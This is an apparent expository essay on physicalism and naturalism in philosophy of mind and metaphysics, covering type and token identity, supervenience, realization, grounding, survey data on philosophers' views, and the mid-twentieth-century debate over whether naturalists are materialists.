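# Physicalism and Naturalism: A Claim About What Exists and a Commitment to Natural Explanation

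## What physicalism and naturalism each claim

Physicalism is the thesis that everything is physical or depends wholly on what is physical. Naturalism is a looser outlook on which nature is all there is, or all that an explanation may appeal to, and the sciences are the best guide to it. Many philosophers hold both, and the two are easy to confuse. But a philosopher might think that pain is not a physical state, that it arises from brain activity according to regular laws, and that scientists will find those laws. This philosopher rejects physicalism, because on this view a complete physical description of a person in pain would leave out the pain. The view is still naturalist in at least one common sense, because it excludes spirits and miracles and looks to science for an explanation of pain.

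### Physicalism

Daniel Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), compares physicalism with two older claims. The Greek philosopher Thales supposedly held that everything is water, and George Berkeley, in the eighteenth century, held that everything is mental. All three are claims about the nature of the actual world and everything in it. Physicalists can accept that the world contains living things, thoughts, moral duties and social institutions, but they hold that such things are physical, or at least stand in some close relation to the physical.

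A bank loan shows what that relation might be. Measuring the contract's physical properties would not reveal the loan. But according to a physicalist, all the physical facts together, including those about the brains, bodies and documents of everyone involved, are enough for the loan to exist. Philosophers say that the facts about the loan supervene on the physical facts, meaning that they could not differ unless some physical fact differed too.

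Physicalism was earlier called materialism. Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap introduced the word "physicalism" in the 1930s. They belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who regarded metaphysics as nonsense, and the physicalism that later writers often attribute to them is the linguistic thesis that every statement has the same meaning as some physical statement. Philosophers have since dropped that thesis but kept the word, and Stoljar uses "physicalism" and "materialism" interchangeably. Some writers prefer "physicalism" because materialists traditionally held that everything is matter, inert stuff with shape and motion, whereas physicists also recognize forces such as gravity.

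The definition leaves physicalists to state what counts as physical and how tightly everything else must depend on it, and they disagree on both points.

### Naturalism about what exists and naturalism about method

Philosophers agree even less on a definition of naturalism. David Papineau, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), traces the current usage to American debates in the first half of the twentieth century. John Dewey, Ernest Nagel, Sidney Hook and Roy Wood Sellars wanted to bring philosophy closer to science. They held that reality contains nothing supernatural, and that people should use the scientific method to investigate all of it, including the "human spirit." Papineau points out that the great majority of philosophers today would accept this much, so calling someone a naturalist in this sense conveys little. Because the label is flattering, philosophers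 with mild commitments define it loosely enough to include themselves, while those with stronger commitments define it more strictly.

Naturalism can be split into two parts. Ontological naturalism is the view that there are no supernatural entities or forces. Methodological naturalism is the view that people should investigate the world, including the mind, by the methods typical of the sciences.

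Ontological naturalism comes in different strengths. In the strong version that Papineau treats as central, everything in space and time is either identical to something physical or constituted by physical things, which is very nearly physicalism. He also describes a weaker version from the middle of the nineteenth century, when physicists came to accept that energy is conserved. This principle ruled out mental forces that arose spontaneously, since they might have added energy to the world. It still allowed mental forces that obeyed strict laws, because these could store potential energy and release it as bodily movement. Many scientists of the period believed in such forces, and the phrase "nervous energy" comes from their theories. The forces were basic and nonphysical, but investigators could hope to state their laws. Papineau calls this view a species of ontological naturalism that "falls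 short of full physicalism."

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong accepted both naturalism and physicalism but treated them as separate claims. Stephen Mumford's chapter *Naturalism* (2007) lists among Armstrong's theses that the world is nothing but a single system in space and time and, separately, that a completed physics would describe that world completely. Someone could accept the first thesis and reject the second, for example by holding that living tissue obeys its own laws.

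A philosopher can also be a naturalist about method but not about what exists. Hilary Putnam argued that people are entitled to believe in numbers and sets because the best-supported scientific theories cannot do without them. He thus treats science as the final authority on what to believe in. But numbers, if they exist, are not in space or time, so Papineau, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism*, counts Putnam as a naturalist in method who accepts non-natural facts.

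The term "methodological naturalism" has two uses. Papineau uses it for the view that philosophers and scientists are engaged in essentially the same enterprise, and that both seek knowledge of the natural world that answers to observation. Philosophers of religion, and American courts in disputes over school biology, use it for a narrower rule within science, that scientific explanations do not appeal to supernatural causes. A devout chemist can follow the narrower rule and still reject the broader commitment, believing that prayer or scripture yields truths about the world that science will never reach.

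### What "supernatural" means

Naturalists of every kind reject the supernatural, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

On one reading, naturalism is a claim about causes. Keith Augustine's *A Defense of Naturalism* (2001) defines a supernatural cause as "a nonnatural cause of an event within nature," so naturalism is the position that every caused event within nature has a natural cause. Numbers are compatible with naturalism so defined, because they do not cause anything. But the definition is only as clear as the word "natural." Augustine declines to equate it with "physical," partly because nobody has decisively refuted the argument that physical explanations leave out what experience feels like. He then tries "physical or supervenient upon the physical," but finds that this excludes numbers from nature and leaves "physical" undefined.

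Other writers count something as natural if it follows laws. Internet Infidels, a website that publishes defenses of naturalism, contrasts diseases caused by microbes with diseases caused by demons. Doctors can learn how microbes behave and how to stop them, but they could learn nothing comparable about demons, which are supposedly "unconstrained by the laws of nature." By this standard, a ghost that reliably appeared whenever a room fell below a certain temperature would not be supernatural, wherever it came from.

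"Supernatural" can also mean whatever lies beyond the reach of science. Wikipedia's *Metaphysical naturalism* defines the position as the view that there is nothing but elements, principles and relations "of the kind studied by the natural sciences." This definition makes it harder to accept moral values and numbers as real, though nobody thinks of them as ghostly. What counts as natural also changes as the sciences change. Many serious scientists of Newton's day rejected his force of gravity as too spooky.

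These differences affect what counts as natural. Suppose each person has a nonphysical soul that moves the body according to exact laws that experimenters can measure. The soul is supernatural if that means a cause from outside the physical world, but natural if that means something that follows laws or that scientists can study. A philosopher who says naturalism rules out souls therefore has to explain which definition they are using.

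Thomas Raleigh, in *The Emptiness of Naturalism*, argues that philosophers should stop using the word "naturalism" in their theories. He imagines that investigators establish beyond reasonable doubt that ghosts exist and sometimes affect things. One theorist concludes that nature includes ghosts, and another that some of what exists is not natural. Raleigh thinks they disagree only about a word, since both accept the same ghosts. He extends the point to God and to nonphysical consciousness. He seems right that the label alone settles nothing. But he also grants that the theorists might have a real disagreement if one thought that ghosts consist of particles already known to physics and the other thought they required a new fundamental kind of stuff. That is close to a dispute about physicalism. They could also disagree about whether ghosts obey laws. Both disputes would remain after the theorists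 defined their terms, so the sensible response is to define "supernatural" each time rather than give up the word "naturalism."

### Holding one without the other

Trust in scientific method and belief in physicalism can come together or separately, and each of the four combinations has a recognizable holder.

| | Accepts physicalism | Rejects physicalism |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on scientific method to learn what exists | David Papineau | David Chalmers |
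| Does not rely on scientific method | Democritus | A Cartesian who relies on revelation |

Papineau thinks scientific discoveries made physicalism the reasonable view. Physiologists studied nerve cells in detail during the twentieth century and found no physical effects that called for special mental or vital forces. He accepts physicalism because of this research and the physics that preceded it.

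The Australian philosopher Chalmers holds a view like that of the imagined philosopher of pain. He calls it naturalistic dualism, the view that conscious experience is not physical but laws of nature connect it to the physical world. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, he argues that consciousness fits badly into the usual picture of the natural world, so philosophers must revise their conception of either consciousness or nature, and he revises the latter. Papineau lists him among the philosophers who understand "naturalism" in a generous sense.

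Democritus, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, supposedly said that "all is atoms and the void." He reached his view long before anyone had worked out the methods of modern science, so he could neither follow nor reject them. Stoljar warns against reading too much continuity into the history. Newton added forces to the atoms and the void, so any physicalist after him must mean something different from Democritus. The example still illustrates that physicalism is a claim about what the world contains, not about how anyone should find that out. A person today could believe it just because an admired teacher said so.

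René Descartes held in the seventeenth century that a non-material mind acts on the body. He was also a working physicist, so he does not belong in the bottom row. The example there is a follower who believes in the soul on religious authority and ranks that authority above science. Dualism alone would not put anyone in that row. Gertler writes in *Dualism* that theological concerns, such as explaining how a soul could survive into an afterlife, historically motivated dualism, but that most contemporary philosophical arguments for it are "entirely naturalistic."

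### Doctrines that people confuse with physicalism

Because of its connection with physics, physicalism often arrives as part of a package. Stoljar's supplement to his main article, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism and Associated Doctrines*, goes through eleven doctrines that people associate with it. Most of them do not follow from it:

- Methodological naturalism is a view about how to inquire, whereas physicalism is a view about what there is.
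- Epistemic optimism is the belief that human beings can use science to explain the whole world. A physicalist may think that human minds are not up to the job.
- The unity of science is the idea that all the sciences will or should merge into one, usually physics. This is a view about how scientists ought to proceed.
- Explanatory reductionism is the idea that all genuine explanations are in the terms of physics. A physicalist can reply that biologists and economists study patterns in the physical world that do not concern physicists.
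- The generality of physics is the idea that any event falling under a law of another science also falls under a law of physics. This seems to presuppose that the other sciences have laws, and a physicalist need not agree.
- Causal closure is the idea that every event with a cause has a physical cause. Many physicalists believe it, but a physicalist could doubt that causation is real at all.
- Empiricism is the view that all knowledge, except perhaps knowledge of concepts, rests on sensory experience. It concerns the justification of beliefs.
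- Nominalism is the denial of abstract objects such as numbers. Philosophers usually take physicalism to be about how our world happens to be, and treat the existence of numbers as a separate issue.

The remaining three are harder to separate from physicalism. Stoljar thinks it is reasonable to say that if physicalism is true, there is a final theory of the world, as long as a theory doesn't have to be something people can write down or understand. He also suggests, more tentatively, that this theory would make no essential reference to anyone's point of view.

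Atheism is the most disputed of the eleven. Stoljar says only that it seems to follow if God is essentially nonphysical, and then only on some interpretations of what is possible and necessary. If God exists necessarily, however the world might have turned out, then no world physically like ours lacks God, and a definition of physicalism that requires only supervenience is compatible with God's existence. In *Naturalism and Physicalism* (2006), Evan Fales states that naturalism and physicalism both entail atheism, which he understands as the denial of a perfectly good, all-powerful, disembodied creator. Physicalism conflicts with such a creator fairly directly, because the creator is disembodied by definition. The inference from naturalism needs more argument, since several theists cited by Raleigh, among them the philosopher Fiona Ellis and the theologian Arthur Peacocke, hold that God is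 part of the natural world.

### How many philosophers hold each view

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed academic philosophers in autumn 2020, and 1,785 completed the questionnaire, a little under a quarter of those invited. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 51.9 percent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32.1 percent non-physicalism. On a separate question about the nature of philosophy, 50.2 percent accepted or leaned towards naturalism and 31.1 percent non-naturalism. These percentages exclude people who skipped a question or said they did not know the issue well enough, and there were more of those on naturalism (236) than on physicalism (52).

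Philosophers who accept one view tend to accept the other. In the 2020 survey, the correlation between naturalism and physicalism was 0.62 across the 1,231 respondents whose answers PhilPapers could compare, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. That is high for a survey of this kind, but answers to one question still account for only about 38 percent of the variation in answers to the other. In the 2009 survey, the correlation between the opposing answers, non-naturalism and non-physicalism, was 0.497, the second highest in PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*. The 2009 survey covered a narrower group of departments, so the higher figure for 2020 does not show that the link between the two views has strengthened.

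Atheism is more popular than physicalism. In 2020, 67 percent of respondents accepted or leaned towards atheism. At least 230 atheists must have answered the question about the mind without choosing physicalism, even if every physicalist in the survey was an atheist.

The figures on naturalism need more caution than those on physicalism. The question offered a choice between "naturalism" and "non-naturalism," so respondents had to supply their own definition, and philosophers use this word in more varied senses than most. The physicalism question concerned only the mind, so a philosopher could choose physicalism and still believe in nonphysical numbers. Of the respondents, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards Platonism, the view that abstract objects exist.

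## Physicalism: everything is fixed by the physical

Physicalists today hold that the physical facts fix all the other facts. The Vienna Circle meant something very different by "physicalism".

### From a language to a claim about the world

Neurath, who coined the word "physicalism", was a socialist who wanted workers to help plan the economy and decide what scientists should study. Symons (2024), in *Neurath's Physicalism*, explains that Neurath thought this would take a language everyone could share. People would describe things by when, where and how they happen, in the same everyday words they use for cows and calves, and drop expressions that came from magic, theology or metaphysics. He did not expect sociologists to derive their laws from physics, and he did not want a theory of what everything ultimately is, because he thought such theories hindered communication.

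Carnap's version was the stricter thesis about translation, which *Psychology in Physical Language* (Carnap 1932–33) applied to sentences about the mind. Carnap held that "Mr. A is now excited" has the same content as a sentence about the physical structure of A's body, which disposes him to react in certain ways, such as making agitated movements when provoked. He compared this with calling a wooden support firm. Physicists would take that to describe the structure of the wood, and would laugh at the idea of a separate power of firmness behind it. Carnap argued that talk of A's excitement as something beyond his physical structure is meaningless, because a sentence has no content beyond what people can test and no test could detect this further thing.

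Carnap denied that this was materialism, though it sounds like it. In *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory*, Crawford quotes Carnap's statement that physicalism has "nothing to do" with theses such as monism or dualism. Crawford also discusses Carl Hempel's 1935 physicalist translation of "Paul has a toothache." Hempel's conditions for verifying the sentence included Paul's words and gestures, his blood pressure, and processes in his central nervous system.

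Paul's toothache is a good test case for the later formulations too. Suppose that whenever Paul is in pain, his brain is in a certain state, B.

In the 1950s, U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart gave up translating statements about pain into physical terms and proposed instead that pain itself is a brain process. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place pointed out that it is not contradictory to say "X has a pain but there is nothing going on in his brain," so the word "pain" does not mean a brain process. But pain could still be one, just as someone's table can be an old packing case although "table" does not mean "packing case." Place offered this as a scientific hypothesis, like the hypothesis that lightning is a motion of electric charges.

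Place also argued that correlation is not enough to support such a hypothesis. The tides are correlated with the moon's motion, but nobody thinks they are the same thing. People accept that lightning is a motion of electric charges because the charges' movement through the air produces the visual stimulation that makes observers report a flash. Physiologists would likewise have to show that processes in Paul's brain explain what he reports about his tooth.

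In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) claimed that sensations are strictly identical to brain processes and "nothing over and above" them. He denied that brain processes merely accompany sensations, because "you cannot correlate something with itself."

Crawford argues that the textbook history exaggerates how far Place and Smart departed from Carnap and Hempel. In that history, Carnap and Hempel thought that one could discover the link between mind and body just by analyzing the meanings of words, and Place and Smart replaced this with an empirical claim. But Hempel can hardly have thought that blood pressure was part of the meaning of "toothache," so his translation of the word into physical terms already relied on physiology. The subject did change, from the sentences of science to sensations themselves. Symons describes how, more broadly, philosophers in the English-speaking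 world took up metaphysics again in the following decades. They looked to physicists to tell them what is real, and made it their own job to fit minds, animals and values into that picture.

Physicalists still use Smart's phrase in the slogan that there is nothing over and above the physical. Philosophers disagree about what makes something physical, but for now mass, electric charge and the activity of nerve cells will do as examples. They also disagree about what "nothing over and above" requires.

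### Identity

The simplest answer is that everything is something physical. But this could be a claim about particular things or about the properties they share. Paul's toothache last Tuesday is a particular event, which philosophers call a token. Pain is a type, and the toothache is an instance of it.

Token physicalism is the view that every particular object, event or process is identical with some physical one. On this view, Paul's toothache last Tuesday was an event in his brain, and his next toothache could be a different kind of brain event.

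Donald Davidson defended a physicalist view of mental events in *Mental Events* (1970). He assumed that mental events cause physical ones, as when a toothache makes Paul reach for the phone, and that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the pair. But he argued that there are no strict laws in mental terms, partly because what people do about one belief or desire always depends on their other beliefs and desires. The law that covers Paul's toothache and the movement of his arm must therefore describe both in physical terms. So the toothache has a physical description, and for Davidson that makes it a physical event.

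Token physicalism is too weak, because some dualists accept it. A property dualist can agree that Paul's toothache is an event in his brain, and that this event involves the firing of certain nerve cells, but hold that its painfulness is a nonphysical property. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* classifies Davidson's own position as a type of property dualism. Smart had earlier worried about a similar objection, that sensations might be brain processes and still have irreducibly psychic properties. He thought it was the subtlest objection he had considered, and the one he was least sure he had answered.

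Token physicalism is also too strong. Stoljar's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. No physical object seems to be identical with the court, since it could change its building and all its judges and remain the same court. Yet this is no reason to doubt physicalism.

Type physicalism rules out property dualism because it holds that every property is identical with a physical property. On this view, being in pain is the same thing as being in state B, just as temperature is the same thing as mean molecular kinetic energy, so hurting cannot be a nonphysical property.

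Creatures with very different brains seem to share mental states, which is a problem for type physicalism. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam argued that a type physicalist would have to find a physical and chemical state that every creature in pain is in, including mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Since the theory is meant to cover every mental state, a single counterexample would refute it, such as an octopus and a mammal that are both hungry but whose brains are in different states. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that such a counterexample exists.

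Putnam did not claim to have proved this. He noted that octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells, so evolution might conceivably have arrived at the same brain state for pain everywhere. He also anticipated the reply that "state B or the octopus's state" is one physical state, and dismissed it as ad hoc. Type physicalism still has supporters. In a 2021 paper, Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker defend a version that they think is compatible with the appearance that different brains can be in the same mental state. But even if type physicalism is true, it is a bad definition of physicalism, because the discovery that octopuses feel pain through a different brain state would count against it without giving anyone a reason to think that octopuses have souls.

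### Supervenience

David Lewis compared the world to a picture printed in dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or no dot at each point, so two pictures with the same dots in the same places cannot differ in their symmetry. Supervenience physicalism holds that the physical facts about the world determine all the other facts in the same way.

Philosophers state this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Physicalism is true of our world if every possible world that duplicates it physically duplicates it in every respect. This definition needs adjusting because there might be a world with all our physical facts plus a ghost, and that possibility should not refute a physicalist who thinks our world has no ghosts. Justin Tiehen's survey *Physicalism* (2018) gives Frank Jackson's solution, which is to consider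 only minimal physical duplicates, worlds that contain nothing beyond what their physical facts require.

This formulation requires that Paul have a toothache in every minimal physical duplicate of our world, but not that his pain be identical with state B. It also allows an octopus to be in pain through a different brain state, and the Seventh Circuit to exist without being identical with any physical object.

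What physicalism claims depends on which worlds count as possible. Some things, such as traveling faster than light, are impossible only because of our world's laws of nature. A claim is naturally necessary if it is true in every possible world with our laws. It is metaphysically necessary if it is true in every possible world, whatever its laws. For example, it is metaphysically necessary that red things are colored.

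If Chalmers's naturalistic dualism is right, Paul has his toothache in every possible world with our physical facts and our laws, and pain supervenes on the physical with natural necessity. But Chalmers thinks the laws connecting brain states with experiences could have been different, so on his view there is a possible world physically just like ours where Paul's brain is in state B but he feels nothing. Physicalists deny that such a world is possible. They have to claim that the physical facts fix everything with metaphysical necessity, because if natural necessity were enough, Chalmers would count as a physicalist.

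Nearly everyone agrees that physicalism requires supervenience of this strong kind. Whether it requires anything more is harder to say, as an example from Kit Fine shows. The set whose only member is Socrates exists in any world where Socrates exists, and worlds that are alike with respect to Socrates cannot differ with respect to the set. But the set is an abstract object and Socrates was a man, so the facts about one thing can supervene on the facts about another even when the two have completely different natures.

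A necessitation dualist holds that Paul's toothache is a nonphysical state, distinct from B, but that B brings it about in every possible world where B occurs. Every physical duplicate of Paul's world then contains his toothache, so this view meets the definition of supervenience physicalism even though it treats the toothache as something additional and nonphysical. Dualists who think that the laws of nature could not have been different are in much the same position, because they hold that whatever is naturally necessary is also metaphysically necessary.

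Some physicalists reply that necessitation dualism is incoherent. They appeal to David Hume's principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things, which implies that if B and the pain are distinct, one could occur without the other. But philosophers dispute the principle, and Fine's example is a problem for it, since Socrates and the set containing only him seem to be distinct and necessarily connected. A defender could restrict the principle to concrete things, but would then have to explain why it holds only for them.

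Most philosophers have instead accepted that supervenience is too weak to define physicalism. A necessitation dualist accepts without explanation that pain always comes with B. Terence Horgan and others argue that a physicalist must be able to explain why the mental supervenes on the physical. Philosophers have therefore looked for a relation that would explain it.

### Realization and grounding

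Andrew Melnyk's answer starts from the idea that some properties consist in having a state that does a certain job. Suppose that being in pain is having a state that injury normally causes and that makes a creature wince and avoid whatever injured it. In Paul, state B does this job, and in an octopus a different state does. Philosophers say that B realizes pain in Paul. On this account, physicalism is the view that every property is either physical or realized by something physical.

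Realization explains why the physical facts necessitate the mental ones, which the necessitation dualist leaves unexplained. If being in pain is just having a state that does a certain job, and Paul's brain is in such a state, then nothing more is needed for him to be in pain, and no physical duplicate of his world could lack his toothache. This supports physicalism only if the state doing the job is physical. Putnam thought that pain was a functional state of the whole organism, but he noted that a body together with a soul could have the right functional organization, so a dualist could accept his account of pain and hold that the soul does part of the job.

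The obvious objection is that hurting may not be a job at all. Anyone who finds it plausible that Paul's duplicate could wince and call the dentist without feeling anything will reject Melnyk's account of pain. Stoljar discusses a more technical problem, which Melnyk himself noticed. The description of the job mentions other properties, such as avoiding something, and physicalism has to hold of these too. Avoidance is unlikely to be a single physical property, since people and octopuses avoid things by very different movements. If avoiding something is instead doing another job, the description of that job will mention still more properties, and the account may never end.

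Jessica Wilson and Sydney Shoemaker define realization in terms of causal powers, which are what a property enables its owner to do. State B can make Paul wince and can also make a scanner show a particular pattern. Pain can make him wince but does not, as such, produce that pattern. So the powers of pain are a subset of the powers of B, and in that sense B realizes pain. The octopus's state also has the powers of pain, but its other powers differ from B's.

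This works well if a property is nothing more than its causal powers. But if a property can have a further nature, pain might have only powers that B already has, and still have a feel that does not depend on B at all. The subset relation would then hold even though pain was something extra, and a physical duplicate of Paul might lack it. Wilson has replied that physicalism may not require supervenience, but few others are willing to give up that requirement.

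Other philosophers appeal to grounding, the relation between two facts when one holds in virtue of the other. Paul is in pain in virtue of being in state B, but not vice versa. Grounding physicalism is the view that every property is either physical or grounded in a physical property. Its defenders do not have to define pain by its causal role or list its causal powers, and most of them treat grounding as a basic notion that needs no definition.

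Fine's example also raises a problem for grounding. The set containing Socrates is a standard example of something grounded in something else, because it exists in virtue of Socrates existing. If the difference between a man and a set showed that supervenience allows things of a different nature, it seems to show the same about grounding. In the PhilPapers listing, Amanda Bryant concludes that grounding improves on supervenience in some ways but arguably shares some of its difficulties. Adam Pautz, also listed there, accepts that a few very general laws of grounding might cover everything in nature that has no feelings, but argues that consciousness would need many special ones. A view with a separate law for each kind of experience looks a good deal like dualism, whether the laws concern causes or grounds.

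Lewis also defined physicalism as the view that every fundamental property is physical, where fundamental properties are the ones on which all the rest depend. On this definition, Paul's pain can be real and distinct from B, as long as it is not fundamental. A necessitation dualist who takes pain to be fundamental therefore does not count as a physicalist. Gabriel Rabin thinks this definition captures what many people who talked about supervenience had in mind. But it also seems to make physicalism require a bottom level. If every particle consisted of smaller ones without end, there might be no fundamental properties, and it would be odd for physicalism to depend on that.

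### Physicalism without reduction

Critics often describe physicalism as reductionism. Whether they are right depends on which sense of "reduction" they mean. One sense is defining mental words in physical terms. According to Stoljar, almost no physicalist since the 1950s has been a reductionist in this sense without qualification, and Smart explicitly denied that sensation statements translate into statements about the brain.

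Reduction can also be a relation between theories. Ernest Nagel held that scientists reduce one theory to another when they can derive it from the other using "bridge laws" that connect their vocabularies. A bridge law for pain would be that a creature is in pain if and only if its brain is in state B. Octopuses are a problem for this law too, as would be anything that could feel pain without nerve cells. But a physicalist doesn't need such laws, since state B can be enough for Paul's pain even if other creatures feel pain without it.

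In a third sense, reductionists hold that mental properties are identical with physical ones, which is type physicalism again. Nonreductive physicalists deny this but still think mental properties depend entirely on physical ones. Tiehen thinks this nonreductive view is plausibly the leading version of physicalism today. Davidson held an early version of it. He rejected laws connecting the mental and the physical, but wrote that two events could not be "alike in all physical respects but differing in some mental respect."

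### Whether one could work out the rest

Reductionism can also be a claim about what someone could know by reasoning. Suppose P is a complete physical description of the world and T is a complete description of everything in it. If physicalism is true, then "if P, then T" is true in every possible world. A priori physicalists think that someone who knew P and reasoned perfectly could work out T without further observation. For example, that person could deduce that Paul has a toothache from a description of his particles. A posteriori physicalists agree that "if P, then T" is necessary, but think that nobody could know it by reasoning alone.

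Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) persuaded most philosophers to drop the assumption that every necessary truth is knowable by reasoning alone. Chemists needed experiments to discover that water is H2O. Kripke argued that this is still a necessary truth because, given that water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. If some other clear liquid had filled the lakes, they would not have contained water. Smart had called identities of this kind contingent, partly because scientists might one day give them up.

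A posteriori physicalists think pain is similar. On their view, state B necessitates pain, but no one could deduce this from a description of B. This would explain why it is easy to imagine a physical duplicate of Paul who feels nothing, although such a person is impossible. It would also undermine the argument that the feeling of pain must be nonphysical because a scientist could know every physical fact about pain without knowing what it feels like.

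Jackson objects that the case of water does not support this. The description P includes the fact that H2O molecules fill the lakes and fall as rain. Anyone who understands "water" as a name for the stuff that does these things can work out from P that water is H2O. Only someone who does not already know P needs experiments to learn this.

The objection generalizes. Suppose that "if P, then T" is necessary but knowable only by observation. Suppose also that every truth of this kind follows from some ordinary empirical fact, as "water is H2O" follows from the fact that H2O fills the lakes. Then, for some empirical fact F, one can know by reasoning alone that if P and F are both true, so is T. But if physicalism is true, P already includes F, at least implicitly. So one can know "if P, then T" by reasoning alone, which contradicts the first supposition.

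To avoid this conclusion, an a posteriori physicalist has to reject the second supposition and hold that some necessary truths are empirical without following from any other empirical fact. The connection between B and pain could be one of them. But then it is unlike the connection between H2O and water, and the physicalist needs some other reason to believe in it. A priori physicalists avoid this problem, but they have to explain how a perfect reasoner could deduce from facts about nerve cells that Paul's tooth hurts.

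Some physicalists would make a priori entailment part of the definition of physicalism. This would exclude the necessitation dualist, because nobody could deduce a brute connection between B and a nonphysical pain. Tiehen objects that physicalism is a claim about what the world is like, so its definition should not mention what anyone could know. He also thinks that if a posteriori physicalism is untenable, its opponents should have to show this by argument rather than exclude it by definition.

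## Naturalism as a commitment to method: Dewey, Quine and Chomsky

Unlike physicalists, many naturalists say they are committed only to a method and leave it to inquirers to find out what exists. Critics have replied that anyone who follows this method has already chosen materialism.

### Sheldon's charge

When Dewey began his career, the word "naturalism" suggested something close to materialism. Verhaegh, in *Columbia Naturalism and the Analytic Turn*, quotes Dewey's 1901 definition, on which naturalists reduce mental and moral processes to "the terms and categories of the natural sciences." Dewey and F. J. E. Woodbridge built a school of like-minded philosophers at Columbia University, but at first they rarely called themselves naturalists. George Santayana made the word more respectable with *The Life of Reason* (1905–6), which treated human beings as part of nature without reducing their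 mental life to anything simpler. By the 1920s Dewey was calling his own philosophy "empirical naturalism."

In 1944 the Columbia philosophers and their allies published *Naturalism and the Human Spirit*, a collection that historians often regard as the school's manifesto. John Herman Randall, one of the contributors, wrote that they shared "a community of temper, of method, and even of general outlook," but did not say they shared a theory of what the world is made of.

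W. H. Sheldon, a philosopher at Yale, thought that they did share one. He reviewed the book in 1945, and Dewey, Hook and Nagel replied in *Are naturalists materialists?* (1945). By their summary, Sheldon's central accusation was that naturalism is "materialism pure and simple." He argued that naturalists trust only the scientific method, and that this method cannot yield knowledge of anything mental or spiritual, so when they say that nature is all there is, they can only mean physical nature. He concluded that they had taken a side in the old conflict between materialists and idealists rather than settling it.

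Paul's toothache illustrates the charge. A scientist can take Paul's pulse, examine the nerve and watch him hold his jaw. If none of this gives any knowledge of the pain, then someone who trusts only such methods has excluded the pain from nature before investigating it. The naturalists' method would then contain a hidden claim about what exists.

### What the naturalists accepted and refused

In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel's former student Patrick Suppes judges from the style that Nagel wrote most of the reply. Thayer (1967), in *Nagel, Ernest (1901–1985)*, explains that Nagel distinguished two possible meanings of "materialism." One is the view that psychological terms such as "fear" or "feeling of beauty" are reducible to, or follow logically from, physical terms such as "weight," "length" and "molecule." Nagel said that naturalists are not materialists in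 this sense.

The other is the view that mental events depend on the organization of human bodies and are aspects of it. Nagel accepted this view and concluded that no disembodied spirits direct natural events and that nobody survives the disintegration of the body. He kept the same position in a later essay, "Naturalism Reconsidered." Hauptli (2014), in *Lecture Supplement on Dewey's Experience and Nature*, quotes the two theses that Nagel called central to naturalism in that essay. The first is that organized matter has causal primacy, and the second is that the variety of things, with their qualities and functions, is "an irreducible feature of the cosmos."

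Paul's toothache is real, and a description of his nerve cells does not mean the same as "Paul is in pain." But there could be no toothache without a suitably organized body.

This answers Sheldon only if materialism is a thesis about vocabulary, which it has hardly ever been since the 1950s. Nagel's position is close to that of today's nonreductive physicalists, so by present standards he accepted most of what Sheldon accused him of. He left open how strictly the mental depends on the physical. If pain depends on organized matter only because of the laws our world happens to have, Chalmers could agree with everything Nagel said. Philosophers did not yet routinely put this question in terms of possible worlds, and the distinction between two senses of "materialism" does not answer it.

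Naturalists have a better reply to Sheldon's argument than to his conclusion. Sheldon assumed that "nature" must mean physical nature, but Nagel had already rejected this assumption in 1935, in a passage Verhaegh quotes in *Nagel's Philosophical Development*. Nagel wrote that naturalists have rarely agreed about the principles that govern nature, but "they share a common method by which they support them." He imagined a heaven inhabited and run by disembodied spirits, and thought some of them could claim kinship with naturalism as long as they kept testing their principles.

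On this view, we learn from inquiry that our world contains no spirits. Synnestvedt (2008), in *Arguments Concerning Naturalism*, quotes Hook, who took a similar view, as rejecting the supernatural for lack of evidence and not a priori. But then naturalists are entitled to say only that, as far as anyone can tell, there are no disembodied spirits. Nagel's stronger conclusion, that there can be none, does not follow from the method.

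According to Verhaegh, Nagel takes "nature" to be whatever people come to know through scientific method. One objection to this view, which Dewey also faced, is that it makes nature depend on human beings. Dewey wanted philosophers to start from ordinary experience, build theories to address the problems they found there, and test the results against ordinary experience. According to *Anthropocentric Naturalism*, his critics think this leaves him without a consistent account of an objective nature distinct from human concerns, and his conception of philosophy prevents him from answering them on their own terms. A naturalist can avoid the worst of this objection by distinguishing what people call "nature" from what exists. People change what they count as nature as they learn more, but viruses existed before anyone knew about them.

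Sheldon's premise that scientific method cannot reach the mind still needs an answer. A naturalist can point out that people already learn about one another's pains by watching, asking questions and testing guesses, and that psychologists do the same more carefully. A dentist can find out in this way that Paul is in pain, what caused it and what would relieve it. Sheldon could still ask whether anyone learns what the pain feels like. Dewey admitted that naturalists had made little progress with the mind. In *Anti-Naturalism in Extremis* (1943), he wrote that naturalism "still has a work to do" there, because words such as "mind," "self" and "person" still carried beliefs from a pre-scientific period. The claim that science covers the mind was then mostly a plan for future work.

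Dewey also disliked the word "materialism." In the same essay, published in Partisan Review, he noted that modern scientists do not regard matter as the low, inert stuff of Greek and medieval philosophy. Philosophers had defined "matter" by contrast with "spirit," and naturalists had no place for spirit. This is a good reason to reject "materialist" as an insult, but it does not show that materialism is false, since a physicalist can describe the world in terms of mass and charge without mentioning spirit.

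Sheldon published a rejoinder in 1946, and two other philosophers were still debating the question, under the same title, in 1956 and 1957.

### Sellars's doubts and Kim's history

Roy Wood Sellars, who taught at the University of Michigan, belonged to the same movement. In 1922 he wrote "We are all naturalists now," but he worried that this common naturalism was so vague that it could cover an immense diversity of opinion.

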